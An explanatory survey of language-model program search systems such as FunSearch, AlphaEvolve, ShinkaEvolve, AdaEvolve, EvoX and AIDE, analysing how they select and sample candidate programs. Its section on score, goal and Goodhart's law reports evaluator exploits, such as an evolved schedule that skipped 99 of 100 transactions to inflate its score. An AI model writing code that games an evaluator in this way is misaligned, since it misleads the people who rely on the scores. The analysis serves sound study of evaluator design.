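# Score-guided program search by language models as repeated selection

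## The search loop and the terms it needs

In score-guided program search, a large language model writes computer programs, an automatic test scores each one, and the best-scoring programs go back to the model as material for its next attempts. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known systems of this kind, and researchers now use the method on open problems in mathematics, scheduling in data centres and machine-learning experiments. It suits problems where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, considers only such problems. FunSearch needs little more than a function that measures how good a proposed solution is.

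The search will raise whatever number the scoring function returns, but that number is only a stand-in for what the people running the search want. How strongly the search optimizes the number, and how that affects what they want, depends on how the loop works.

### Four steps

A search begins with a task description, a first program (which can be trivial) and an evaluator, meaning the code or model that turns a program into a score. Every program that the language model writes and submits for scoring is a candidate. The loop then repeats four steps:

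1. Propose. The language model receives a prompt that contains the task and one or more earlier candidates, and it writes a new candidate. The earlier candidate that serves as the basis for the new one is its parent.
2. Score. The evaluator runs the new candidate and returns a number. FunSearch throws away candidates that crash, run out of time or produce invalid output.
3. Store. The candidate goes into a database together with its score.
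4. Choose. A sampling rule picks the stored candidates that will appear in the next prompt. It favours high scores, but most systems also leave room for weaker programs that differ from the leaders.

One round of this is a generation. A run is one search started independently of any others; many papers call it a seed.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write the whole loop in six lines of pseudocode, only one of which calls the language model. The rest is ordinary software, including the fourth step, which determines what the model sees but is easy to overlook because no one looks at its output. In the system that *Progress over Points* (2025) describes, for instance, the sampler fills each prompt with a parent, some of the top-scoring programs and some random picks from outside the top group, all with their measurements.

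The first step varies more between systems. Usually the model writes each candidate in response to a single request, without being able to test it first. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single request with a persistent agent that designs and runs experiments on the program between evaluations. The loop around the agent still scores programs and builds on earlier ones.

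Among standard optimisation methods, hill-climbing is the most similar to this kind of search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison to explain AlphaEvolve. Suppose someone wants a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. Ordinary hill-climbing starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. The language-model version instead changes a program that builds the graph. A model call takes far more compute than adding or removing an edge, but many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so the search can often work with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

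### Three generations of a packing program

Suppose a depot has forty parcels of different weights and three crates, each with a weight limit. The goal is to find a program that assigns parcels to crates. The evaluator runs each program and scores it by the number of parcels it puts in crates. The starting program loads parcels in order of arrival and stops at the first one that does not fit, which gives a score of 6. Each prompt begins with the task description, followed by the two best programs so far, supplied by the sampler. In each generation the model writes two candidates.

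| Generation | Earlier programs in the prompt (score) | New candidates (score) | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting program (6) | Skip a parcel that does not fit and carry on (10); load the heaviest first (7) | 10 |
| 2 | Heaviest first (7); skip and carry on (10) | Put each parcel in the fullest crate that still has room for it (12); a rewrite that crashes (none) | 12 |
| 3 | Skip and carry on (10); fullest crate (12) | Sort the parcels lightest first, then use the fullest crate (15); pick crates at random (9) | 15 |

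By the third generation, the prompt no longer includes the starting program or the heaviest-first program, though both are still in the database. It now shows the model a program that scored 10, a program that scored 12 and the difference between the two.

The scores here determine which programs enter the prompt, and they also appear beside those programs as text the model can use. AlphaEvolve's prompts also include scores as text. A sample prompt in its white paper, for a program that trains an image classifier, shows an earlier version with an average score of 0.513, then the current version with 0.624, followed by a request for further improvement.

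### From random edits to informed ones

The loop is older than language models. Genetic programming, a branch of evolutionary computation, also keeps a pool of programs, varies them, and retains the ones that score well. Its weak point was the variation. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolution through Large Models* that nearly all such methods change code at random, which tends to alter its behaviour drastically. They planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, then gave each method a single edit to repair them all. With all five bugs present, random mutation never succeeded in 100,000 trials. A small language model that had learned from code changes on GitHub could fix all five, because it could make several related changes at once. Later systems keep selection roughly as it was but use a language model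 to supply edits that a programmer might plausibly make.

### How the loop differs from best-of-n and from training

Scores can also improve a model's output without a loop. In best-of-n, the model writes n candidates from the task description alone, the evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Drawing candidates this way, with no earlier candidates or scores in the prompt, is called independent sampling. The scores don't affect what the model writes, so every candidate comes from the same distribution.

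Researchers use independent sampling as the control for score-guided search. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,000 programs per task from the description alone and scored them with the same evaluator as the evolved ones. For AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues used a control that gives the model the same initial program every time. This is not quite independent sampling because the prompt contains a program, but that program never changes, so scores cannot influence the model through it.

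In the depot example, best-of-n with the same budget would have the model write six programs from the task description alone. One of the six might well sort the parcels lightest first, and then the loop would have added nothing. Whether feedback helps depends on how likely the model is to write a good program without it, and that has to be measured for each task.

Training is different again, because there the scores change the model. Reinforcement learning, for example, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. A little notation makes the contrast plain. Write G for the language model and x for a candidate:

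- Best-of-n draws every x from G(x | task).
- Score-guided search draws x from G(x | task, parent, other stored candidates). What stands to the right of the bar changes from one generation to the next, and G stays the same.
- Training changes G.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) formalises the search case in much the same way, but also conditions on an instruction about what kind of edit to make, such as a small refinement or a complete redesign.

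Most of these systems do not change the model's weights. FunSearch, for example, uses a frozen model that is not fine-tuned on the problem. If someone deleted the database at the end of a run and gave the model the bare task again, it would write the same sort of program as at the start. The results of selection are held in the stored programs and the prompts made from them, which has the practical advantage that people can read them. Some systems also update the weights. Liu and colleagues list SOAR, which alternates between search and fine-tuning, and ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, which apply reinforcement learning to the model that writes the candidates. In those systems, the scores affect the weights as well as the stored programs and prompts.

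### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is how far choosing by score moves the outcome away from what the model would produce otherwise. Judging it requires some idea of what the model does without a score.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, good or bad. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the edits led back to a program structure that had already appeared, and most of the variation consisted of swapping details such as "left" for "right" inside the same template. The random edits of classical genetic programming showed no comparable effect. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, and the prompts gave the model no task, so the figures may not carry over to long programs with real feedback. Still, the result suggests that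 a model's informed edits are also conventional, and that selection is partly needed to preserve unusual programs that the model would otherwise edit back into familiar forms.

Selection pressure rises when more candidates compete for each place in the prompt and when the sampling rule favours high scores more steeply. It can also rise with the number of generations. Best-of-n selects only once, so its pressure grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of draws. The loop selects again in every generation, starting from the programs kept by the previous selection. In the depot example, the second generation selects among edits to programs that scored 7 and 10, and the third among edits to programs that scored 10 and 12. A program that the model would almost never write from the bare task can become a fairly ordinary next step once the right parent is in the prompt.

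None of this depends on the score being a good one.

### Score, goal and Goodhart's law

The score is the number that the evaluator returns and the search maximises. The goal is what the people who set up the search want. The two usually differ somewhat, and occasionally people make them differ on purpose. Georgiev and colleagues wanted an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The literal score would be the number of touching cylinders, but cylinders that almost touch would add nothing to it, so it would not show when the search was close. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster, although those distances were only a means to the goal.

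Getting the score right can take a long time. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who worked for many months to discover the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions. Both reports can be true because a first version of an evaluator is probably quick to write, but its flaws only show once a search has run against it.

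The depot has such a flaw. Its winning program loads the lightest parcels first and leaves all the heavy ones on the floor. The program contains no bug and no trick, and the count did go up. But if the depot earns its money by weight, the program that scored 15 may well be worse for it than the one that scored 12. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise it. Early on, raising the count also served the goal, since carrying on past an awkward parcel is better than giving up by either standard. Continued selection then favoured a program for which a higher count no longer meant progress toward the goal.

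An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores highly through a gap in the evaluator without doing the task. Suppose the depot's evaluator counts the entries in the list that the program returns but doesn't check that they are different parcels. A program that returns the label of the lightest parcel a thousand times scores 1,000. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar real case, in which the task was to order 100 database transactions so that the whole batch finishes quickly. The evaluator checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that all 100 were there. The best program scheduled one transaction, skipped the other 99, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Georgiev and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics and call it a "cheating phenomenon". It arose partly from evaluators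 that used a discrete approximation of a condition, such as positivity, that has to hold everywhere.

There is no sharp line between an exploit and an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Whether lightest-first loading counts as doing the task depends on what the depot meant by the task, which people rarely write down in full.

Search prompts sometimes include rules about what a program may do. The prompts printed in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), for a program that ranks documents for biology queries, instruct the model to maximise a combined score and prohibit it from reading the correct answers or importing the evaluator. Such rules presumably make the model less likely to propose a forbidden program, but they don't affect how programs are scored, stored or sampled. If the model writes a forbidden program anyway and no check blocks it, the evaluator gives it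 a high score, the database stores it, and the sampler shows it to the model as an example to build on.

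## How FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors turn scores into new programs

Every system in this family has to balance selection against variety. If the sampler always showed the model the current best program, near-copies of that program would soon fill the database, but if it ignored scores, nothing would push the search towards better programs. Most parts of each system's design either strengthen selection or preserve variety, and a few do both.

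### FunSearch: one function inside a fixed skeleton

DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to zero in every position, with addition modulo 3 (so 1 + 1 + 1 and 0 + 1 + 2 both count as zero). The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. Mathematicians know the answer only up to n = 6, and at n = 8 a brute-force search would have to check around 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities.

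For this problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues hand-wrote a skeleton, a loop that starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority string that does not break the rule. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, which initially returns a constant. Because the loop enforces the rule, the score can be just the size of the collection. The skeleton rules out programs with a different structure, which reduces variety before any scoring begins. But it also gives the model fewer chances to write something broken, and the results were better overall.

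The prompt contains two earlier versions of the priority function, named "priority_v0" and "priority_v1" in order of increasing score, followed by an empty function called "priority_v2" for the model to fill in. The prompt leaves out the scores, so only the order indicates which version is better. A model trained on code will presumably continue the sequence with something that looks like a further improvement. The order therefore adds to selection by indicating a direction as well as a starting point. Showing two programs rather than one helps variety, since the model can combine ideas from both.

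FunSearch chooses those two programs in three steps:

1. It picks one of ten islands, which are separate sub-populations, with equal probability. The new program will go back to the same island.
2. Within the island, it groups programs that have identical scores on every test input into clusters. It then picks clusters with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a number called the temperature.
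3. Within each chosen cluster it picks one program, favouring shorter ones.

Most of the selection happens in the second step, which can select very strongly for high scores. The temperature starts at 0.1, falls steadily towards zero while the island collects 30,000 programs, and then jumps back to 0.1. If s is the size of the cap set, then even at the highest temperature, a cluster whose programs build a set with one more string is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a program. Both programs in a prompt will then usually come from the island's highest-scoring clusters.

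Variety has to come from elsewhere, and the clusters help because a thousand programs with the same scores count as one option and cannot crowd out a rarer kind. The preference for short programs applies only among programs with equal scores, so it does not affect selection by score. Shorter programs are also easier for people to read.

Islands preserve variety on a larger scale. Each starts with a copy of the initial program and evolves separately, so a dead end in one does not affect the others. But every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five of its ten islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island. This selects among whole populations and spreads good programs between islands. After enough resets, all ten probably descend from very few ancestors.

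FunSearch used this procedure to find a cap set of 512 strings in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took on the order of a million samples, but only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. If each run sampled about a million programs, the search took roughly 35 million programs per success.

FunSearch did better on a related question, how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. It raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202, though the best upper bound is still 2.756. Part of that gain came from people, who read one of the winning programs, noticed that it treated certain groups of digits alike, and restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry.

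In the supplement to the FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues test which parts of the design matter by removing them one at a time. They ran each version five times on a task whose perfect answer is a set of 3,003 elements. The full system found the perfect answer twice, the version with one program per prompt found it once, and the versions with a single island, no skeleton or no evolution never found it. Two successes out of five against none is weak evidence on its own, but average scores also fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. The single-island version still built large sets, so on this task islands seem to have mattered mainly for getting from a large set to the perfect one.

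The researchers also replaced the language model with random edits they designed themselves and kept everything else the same. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come within 240 elements of the perfect answer. The random edits still did better than the researchers expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure.

### AlphaEvolve: whole files, edited in pieces

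FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python at a time. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on files of hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, a difference Novikov and colleagues attribute partly to stronger models. AlphaEvolve's results improve with better models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

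In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the editable parts of a program with special comments. The rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton, but the editable parts can be spread across a large codebase. The model usually outputs diffs, which specify passages of code to find and what to replace them with. A diff leaves most of the parent program unchanged, so the new program inherits what earlier selection retained, which helps improvements accumulate. For short programs, or when a small change is not enough, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the code completely, which gives up some of that inheritance for more variety.

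AlphaEvolve uses two models to write programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of the candidates, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better idea. Having more candidates strengthens selection, and using two models adds variety because they are less likely than one to keep repeating the same suggestions.

AlphaEvolve can evaluate a new program in stages, starting with a small or easy test and continuing to harder ones only if the early results are good enough. Each stage is an additional round of selection. Fully evaluating one program may take around 100 hours of computing, so rejecting weak programs early leaves far more of the computing budget for promising ones. However, a program that is poor on easy cases but excellent on hard ones would be rejected before it reached the hard tests, so the person who orders the tests has to judge whether such programs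 are likely.

An evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when the user cares about only one of the scores. They suspect that programs scoring well on different measures tend to be built differently, so including them in prompts leads the model to propose more varied programs. A separate language model can grade properties that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, and that grade then serves as another score or as a reason to discard the program.

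The program database combines islands with an idea from an older evolutionary method, MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by characteristics such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. A mediocre program survives if it is the best in its cell, so variety persists between cells despite strict selection within them. Novikov and colleagues describe their database only as inspired by this combination, so readers cannot calculate its selection pressure from the white paper, as they can for FunSearch.

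AlphaEvolve can also evolve its own instructions. The model suggests additions to the prompt, which go into a second database that works like the one for programs.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which uses 7 multiplications instead of 8 for 2×2 matrices, takes 49 when applied twice. Saving a single multiplication matters because large matrices can be divided into blocks, and the same scheme can be applied again at every level. Schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly in this way for general matrices, and a scheme with 47 works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

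AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication scheme indirectly, by evolving a numerical optimiser that searches for such schemes. It started from a standard optimiser. The evaluator ran each candidate optimiser from many random starting points and returned the smallest number of multiplications it found, along with the fraction of starts that reached this number. The fraction is useful because the number of multiplications can only change by whole numbers. Without the fraction, an optimiser that reliably found a 49-multiplication scheme would score the same as one that found it once by luck. The evaluator also rounded the entries of each scheme to whole or half numbers, so that a successful scheme was exact.

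AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser in 15 successive edits, which altered the loss function, the way the search starts and the amount of random noise, among other things. It improved the best known count for 14 of the matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tried.

On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of these searches selected both programs and constructions. Each candidate was a search program with a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, that started from the best construction earlier programs had found. The programs and the constructions improved together over the run. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialised in small refinements. A program that wins late in such a run may be of little use from a fresh start, because the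 search selected it only for improving constructions that were already good.

An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Another evolved rule, for dividing up matrix multiplications, sped up a key part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. In both cases the developers tested the rule on data not used in the search.

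AlphaEvolve has been generally available since July 2026, and other systems now commonly try to beat its 2025 records. One popular problem is to fit 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.6359. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which introduces a system of the same name, reports 2.6360, so systems are now competing over the fourth decimal place on this problem.

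### What AlphaEvolve's ablations can show

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and ran it again on two tasks. The first was matrix multiplication. The second was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. On the matrix task they tried five reduced versions:

- no evolution, the fixed-program control mentioned earlier
- no background information about the problem in the prompt
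- no evolution of the prompt's instructions
- only one small model
- permission to edit only one function

On the kissing number task they tried the first two.

Every removal made the results worse. The paper shows the effects only as curves averaged over three runs, with no numbers in the text, so it is better evidence that the removals hurt the results than of how much they did.

Only the version without evolution is relevant to selection, and it removes both the feedback from scores and the database's protection of variety. Its result shows that the loop as a whole helped on these two tasks, but does not separate the benefit of strong selection from the benefit of variety. None of the other versions removes only the islands or only the MAP-Elites cells. FunSearch's single-island test, though small, is more informative on that question.

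### Four later ways to choose a parent

Several groups have since built systems whose code anyone can inspect. OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, follows AlphaEvolve closely. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is designed to reduce the number of programs a search has to evaluate. AdaEvolve and EvoX, both from 2026, change their own behaviour during a run.

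| System | How it chooses parents | What it keeps | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | A fixed mix, by default 30% exploration and 70% exploitation of good programs | Islands, with fixed rules for retaining both top and diverse programs | A parent and other stored programs |
| ShinkaEvolve | By score relative to the median, with less weight for programs that already have many offspring | An archive of fixed size, divided into islands | A parent with its scores and written feedback, some top programs, some random ones, and periodic advice |
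| AdaEvolve | At random or in proportion to score, in a ratio that depends on recent progress | Every scored program, in islands whose number grows when progress stalls | A parent, other stored programs, and a suggested tactic when progress stalls |
| EvoX | By a rule that a language model rewrites when progress stalls | Every candidate | A parent, the kind of edit wanted, and often other programs for inspiration |

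OpenEvolve's fixed mix is the simplest of these, but it can require manual intervention. *AdaEvolve* reports that OpenEvolve does not converge on the circle problem unless someone stops it after 100 iterations and restarts it with settings for refinement. A fixed ratio cannot shift from the variety that helps early in that search to the strong selection that helps later.

ShinkaEvolve gives each program a weight that is the product of two numbers, and the probability of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

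weight = σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and λ sets how steeply it rises. The first factor is 0.5 for a program at the median and stays just under 1 for even the best program, so score alone can make a program at most twice as likely as a median one to be a parent. Below the median, the weight can fall almost to zero. The first factor therefore mostly excludes poor programs, and the second spreads selection among the rest. A top-scoring program with nine offspring has a weight of at most 0.1, while a median program with no offspring has a weight of 0.5. This rule favors high scores much less strongly than FunSearch's, in which a small lead can make a program thousands of times more likely to be chosen.

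ShinkaEvolve also protects variety in other ways. Before evaluating a new program, it compares the program's code with others on the same island, using a numerical measure of similarity. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system rejects the program if it is not. Programs sometimes migrate between islands, but each island's best program has to stay, so a single leading program cannot take over every island.

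Selection is stronger in the choice of language model. ShinkaEvolve uses several models and sends more requests to those whose programs improve most on their parents. Large gains count disproportionately, which favours a model that occasionally produces a big improvement over one that reliably produces small ones. Every few generations, a language model also summarises what has worked and adds recommendations to the prompt. Past scores can therefore influence a prompt even when the programs that earned them are absent. These recommendations probably make separate lines of search more similar.

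On the circle problem, Lange and colleagues compared this weighting with a version that always takes the best program as the parent. The greedy version improved quickly and then levelled off, while the weighted version kept improving over the run.

AdaEvolve tries to adjust the balance automatically. Each island keeps a running average, G, of its recent squared improvements, where an improvement is a fraction of the island's best score. The probability of exploring is then

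I = 0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G)

if one leaves out a tiny constant. When AdaEvolve explores, it picks a parent at random and asks for something different. Otherwise it picks in proportion to score and asks for a refinement. An island with no recent progress has G = 0 and explores 70% of the time. The intention is that a productive island should refine what it has, while a stalled one should look elsewhere.

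As printed, though, the formula barely changes the probability of exploring. If an island improved its best score by 10% at every step, which would be extraordinary, G would settle at 0.01 and the probability would be about 65%. The paper describes a decisive shift towards exploitation in a circle-packing run after iteration 30, when improvements were below half a percent. By the formula, the probability of exploring should then have been back at almost exactly 70%. The released code may differ from the equation, but the equation doesn't fit the paper's description well.

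In the paper's ablations, replacing the adaptive ratio with OpenEvolve's fixed 30% exploration lowered the average circle score over three runs from 2.629 to 2.591. The drop could mean that adaptation helps, or equally that exploring about 65 to 70% of the time works better than exploring 30% of the time. A comparison with a fixed 70% would have better distinguished the two explanations.

AdaEvolve also selects among islands. It uses a multi-armed bandit method, a standard way to divide trials among options of uncertain value, to give more trials to islands that have recently been productive. It measures each island's gains against the best score on any island, because measured against the island's own best, a rise from 1 to 1.5 would look better than one from 100 to 110. Favouring productive islands strengthens selection, as does regularly copying top programs to a neighbouring island. If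 every island stalls, AdaEvolve starts a new one from a randomly chosen stored program, which restores some variety.

When progress falls low enough, a second language model reads the task, the evaluator and recent failures, and proposes a new tactic, such as switching to a different type of algorithm. The tactic is then added to the prompts. Removing this feature lowered scores the most in the ablations, taking the circle score down to 2.521. On a signal-processing task, the score fell from 0.718 to 0.548. The 0.718 baseline seems too high, because the ablation lists it as a mean, while the main results list it as the best of three runs and give a mean of 0.698. The drop is still large when measured from 0.698. Proposing new tactics seems to have helped more than any adjustment to the odds of picking each parent.

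EvoX, by Liu and colleagues, goes furthest, since it can replace its rule for choosing parents during a run. It begins with uniform random sampling and checks progress after each window of evaluations, usually a tenth of the budget. If the best score has risen too little, a language model writes a new sampling rule. The model receives the results of earlier rules and a summary of the current programs, including how their scores are spread and which parents have been used most. EvoX therefore selects among sampling rules as well as programs. It keeps every candidate it has scored, so a new rule can choose programs that were rarely or never chosen under the previous one.

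In one signal-processing run, EvoX replaced random sampling with a greedy rule at iteration 20. This achieved little because the best program was a simple moving average, and refining it didn't help. At iteration 40, EvoX switched to a rule that drew parents from different score levels and paired programs with different strengths, such as a smooth filter with a quick one. The largest jump in score came about eight iterations later. By iteration 90, EvoX was making small refinements to the best programs, and its final score was 34% higher than that of a search that kept the random rule throughout. One run cannot establish that the new rules caused the jumps, but it does show greedy selection being used too early, before the search had found a program worth refining.

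It's hard to say which of the four systems is best. Using GPT-5 for 100 iterations, Liu and colleagues report average circle scores of 2.632 for EvoX, 2.531 for OpenEvolve and 2.464 for ShinkaEvolve. With Gemini 3 Pro, ShinkaEvolve's average rises to 2.622, so changing the model made about as much difference as changing the system. ShinkaEvolve's developers report that it passed AlphaEvolve's record within 150 evaluations using their own mixture of models. AdaEvolve and EvoX share a code repository, and their developers ran the rival systems themselves, so an independent comparison might well produce a different order.

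### Hill Sampling: one program and no archive

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, ask how much of this machinery a search needs. Their method stores one program, called the incumbent, together with its score. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw N edits of the incumbent x independently from the language model.
2. Run each edited program once and record its score.
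3. If the best new score is equal to or higher than the incumbent's, that program becomes the incumbent. Otherwise x stays.

In the depot example from the previous section, the third generation's prompt would contain only the program that scored 12, and the program that scored 10 would be permanently lost.

For a given N, it is hard to select more strongly than Hill Sampling does, because every new candidate in a round has the same parent and at most one of them influences the next round. Hill Sampling has no islands, archive or reward for diversity. Variety comes from the randomness of the model's output, which a temperature setting controls, and from letting a candidate replace the incumbent when their scores are equal. A different program with the same score may be easier to improve.

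For a fixed total number of candidates, N, the number of edits per round, determines how many rounds the search can run. Beck and colleagues compare N = 64 with N = 512 at the same total, which on circle packing gives 200 rounds or 25. A larger N makes each choice more selective and is easier to run in parallel, but it leaves fewer rounds in which one improvement can build on another.

The search scores the current best program once and never runs it again. Some of these programs contain randomness and score differently on each run, so a lucky score stays on record as the one later candidates have to reach, even if the program that produced it would usually do worse.

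Beck and colleagues also tried adding diversity mechanisms, combinations of several programs, extra exploration and feedback from running the code, and concluded that none was necessary. In their tests, Hill Sampling did better than repeated sampling on circle packing but no better on a problem about sets of integers. Their conclusion seems to conflict with ShinkaEvolve's finding that always editing the best program leads to a plateau, but ShinkaEvolve's search ran for only 150 evaluations, while Hill Sampling could use 12,800 candidates on the same circle problem. With hundreds of edits per round, an unusual edit that escapes a dead end has a fair chance of appearing even without diversity mechanisms. A search limited to 150 evaluations probably has more to gain from islands, filters and offspring counts.

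## How tree-searching research agents choose which experiment to extend

When the candidate is a machine-learning experiment, scoring it means training a model, which may take an hour. A search then tests dozens of candidates a day, not thousands, so the choice of which experiment to extend matters a great deal. These agents usually keep their candidates in a tree. Each node is one complete experiment, with its code, results, any error message and score, and is linked to its parent. At each step the agent picks a node and has the language model draft a new experiment, debug one that crashed or improve one that worked.

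### AIDE: improve the best experiment so far

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, uses about the simplest rule possible. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search for the script with the highest score, such as accuracy on validation data (examples held back from training). A few lines of ordinary code decide each step:

1. If the tree has fewer than a set number of drafts, draft a new experiment from the task description.
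2. Otherwise, if a crashed experiment still has repair attempts left, debug it.
3. Otherwise improve a working experiment, normally the one with the highest score.

Each improvement AIDE makes is a single change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score has a clear cause. The prompt includes a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, so experiments elsewhere in the tree can influence the next one. At the end, AIDE returns the experiment with the highest score.

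AIDE explores less than its tree structure suggests. After the drafts, it tries to improve a working experiment only while that experiment has the best score in the tree. It keeps editing the experiment until a child scores higher, then works from the child and never returns to improve the parent. Most side branches are therefore failed edits of an experiment that once had the best score. This is close to Hill Sampling with one edit per round, plus several starting points and a repair procedure.

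On MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, AIDE with GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent using the same model. On an easier subset, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of competitions by itself and 36.4% with AIDE. Greedy selection can't explain all of that gain. The share of competitions with a valid submission also rose, from 63.6% to 92.4%, and Jiang and colleagues note that the rival agents tended to stop early, while AIDE kept refining for the full 24 hours.

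RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, is more informative about the greedy rule. AIDE with o1-preview was ahead of human experts within the first six hours, but the experts caught up when they had more time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that always extending the best solution so far can trap the search at a local optimum, which no small change improves. On a task to build an agent that solves programming problems in Rust, AIDE kept patching the same approach. On a task with a dependable score, speeding up a piece of GPU code, it beat all nine human experts, who had up to 64 hours.

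Restarting also helped AIDE. With either GPT-4o or o1-preview, it earned medals in nearly twice as many competitions when it had six attempts at each instead of one. A competition counted if any of the six attempts earned a medal, so part of the gain is luck, but the result fits the idea that different runs get stuck in different places.

### Counting the choices behind one node

Suppose AIDE has ten steps to build an image classifier and must write three drafts before it improves anything.

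| Node | Action | Parent | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | None | 71% |
| 2 | Draft | None | Crashes |
| 3 | Draft | None | 74% |
| 4 | Debug | 2 | 78% |
| 5 | Improve | 4 | 77% |
| 6 | Improve | 4 | 81% |
| 7 | Improve | 6 | Crashes |
| 8 | Debug | 7 | 80% |
| 9 | Improve | 6 | 83% |
| 10 | Improve | 9 | 82% |

AIDE returns node 9, which descends from nodes 2, 4 and 6. Three score-based choices lie on that line:

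- AIDE chose node 4 as the parent of node 6 when four experiments had scores.
- It chose node 6 as the parent of node 9 when six had scores.
- It chose node 9 as the final result out of eight.

The step from node 2 to node 4 doesn't count as a score-based choice, because AIDE repaired node 2 after it crashed, without comparing scores. AIDE made six score-based choices over the whole run. Three led to node 9, and the other three picked the parents of nodes 5, 7 and 10, which are not ancestors of node 9. Nodes 5, 7 and 8 may still have affected node 9 through the summary in the prompt.

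Best-of-ten would have made one choice among ten drafts. The three pools here overlap, so multiplying their sizes does not make node 9 the best of 4 × 6 × 8 = 192. Nodes 1 and 3, for example, lost all three times, and beating them again proves nothing new. The earlier choices did change the prompt. The model wrote node 9 from a prompt that included a program scoring 81%, whereas the best of the three drafts it wrote from the task alone scored 74%.

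Some of these choices may also have been wrong. On 1,000 validation images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and node 6 scored only one point higher than node 8. Part of the error cancels because both classifiers were tested on the same images, but a different set of 1,000 images could easily have reversed their order and led the agent to spend the rest of the run on another branch.

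### Adaptive branching: when to start afresh

AIDE in this example never drafts again after node 3, however poor its drafts were. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) replaces that fixed schedule with a new decision at every step. Its method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to give more trials to moves that have worked well. The standard version limits the number of children per node. But a language model can give a new answer every time it receives the same prompt, so a limit of five children, for example, would miss much of what independent sampling can find.

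Adaptive branching tree search has no such limit. Every node has an extra option, GEN, which stands for generating a new child there. A step works as follows:

1. Start at the root, which holds only the task.
2. For each existing child, and for GEN, estimate a probability distribution over the score that it would lead to, using the scores so far.
3. Draw one random value from each distribution and follow the option with the highest value. If that option is a child with children of its own, repeat from step 2 there.
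4. When the draw favours GEN, or the path reaches a candidate without children, have the model write a new candidate at that point. Score it and update the estimates for all its ancestors.

A new child of the root is an independent sample from the task description. Children of other nodes refine their parent's candidate, using a prompt that contains the chain of ancestors with their feedback. The rule for choosing which node to extend therefore determines both whether to sample afresh and which candidate to refine.

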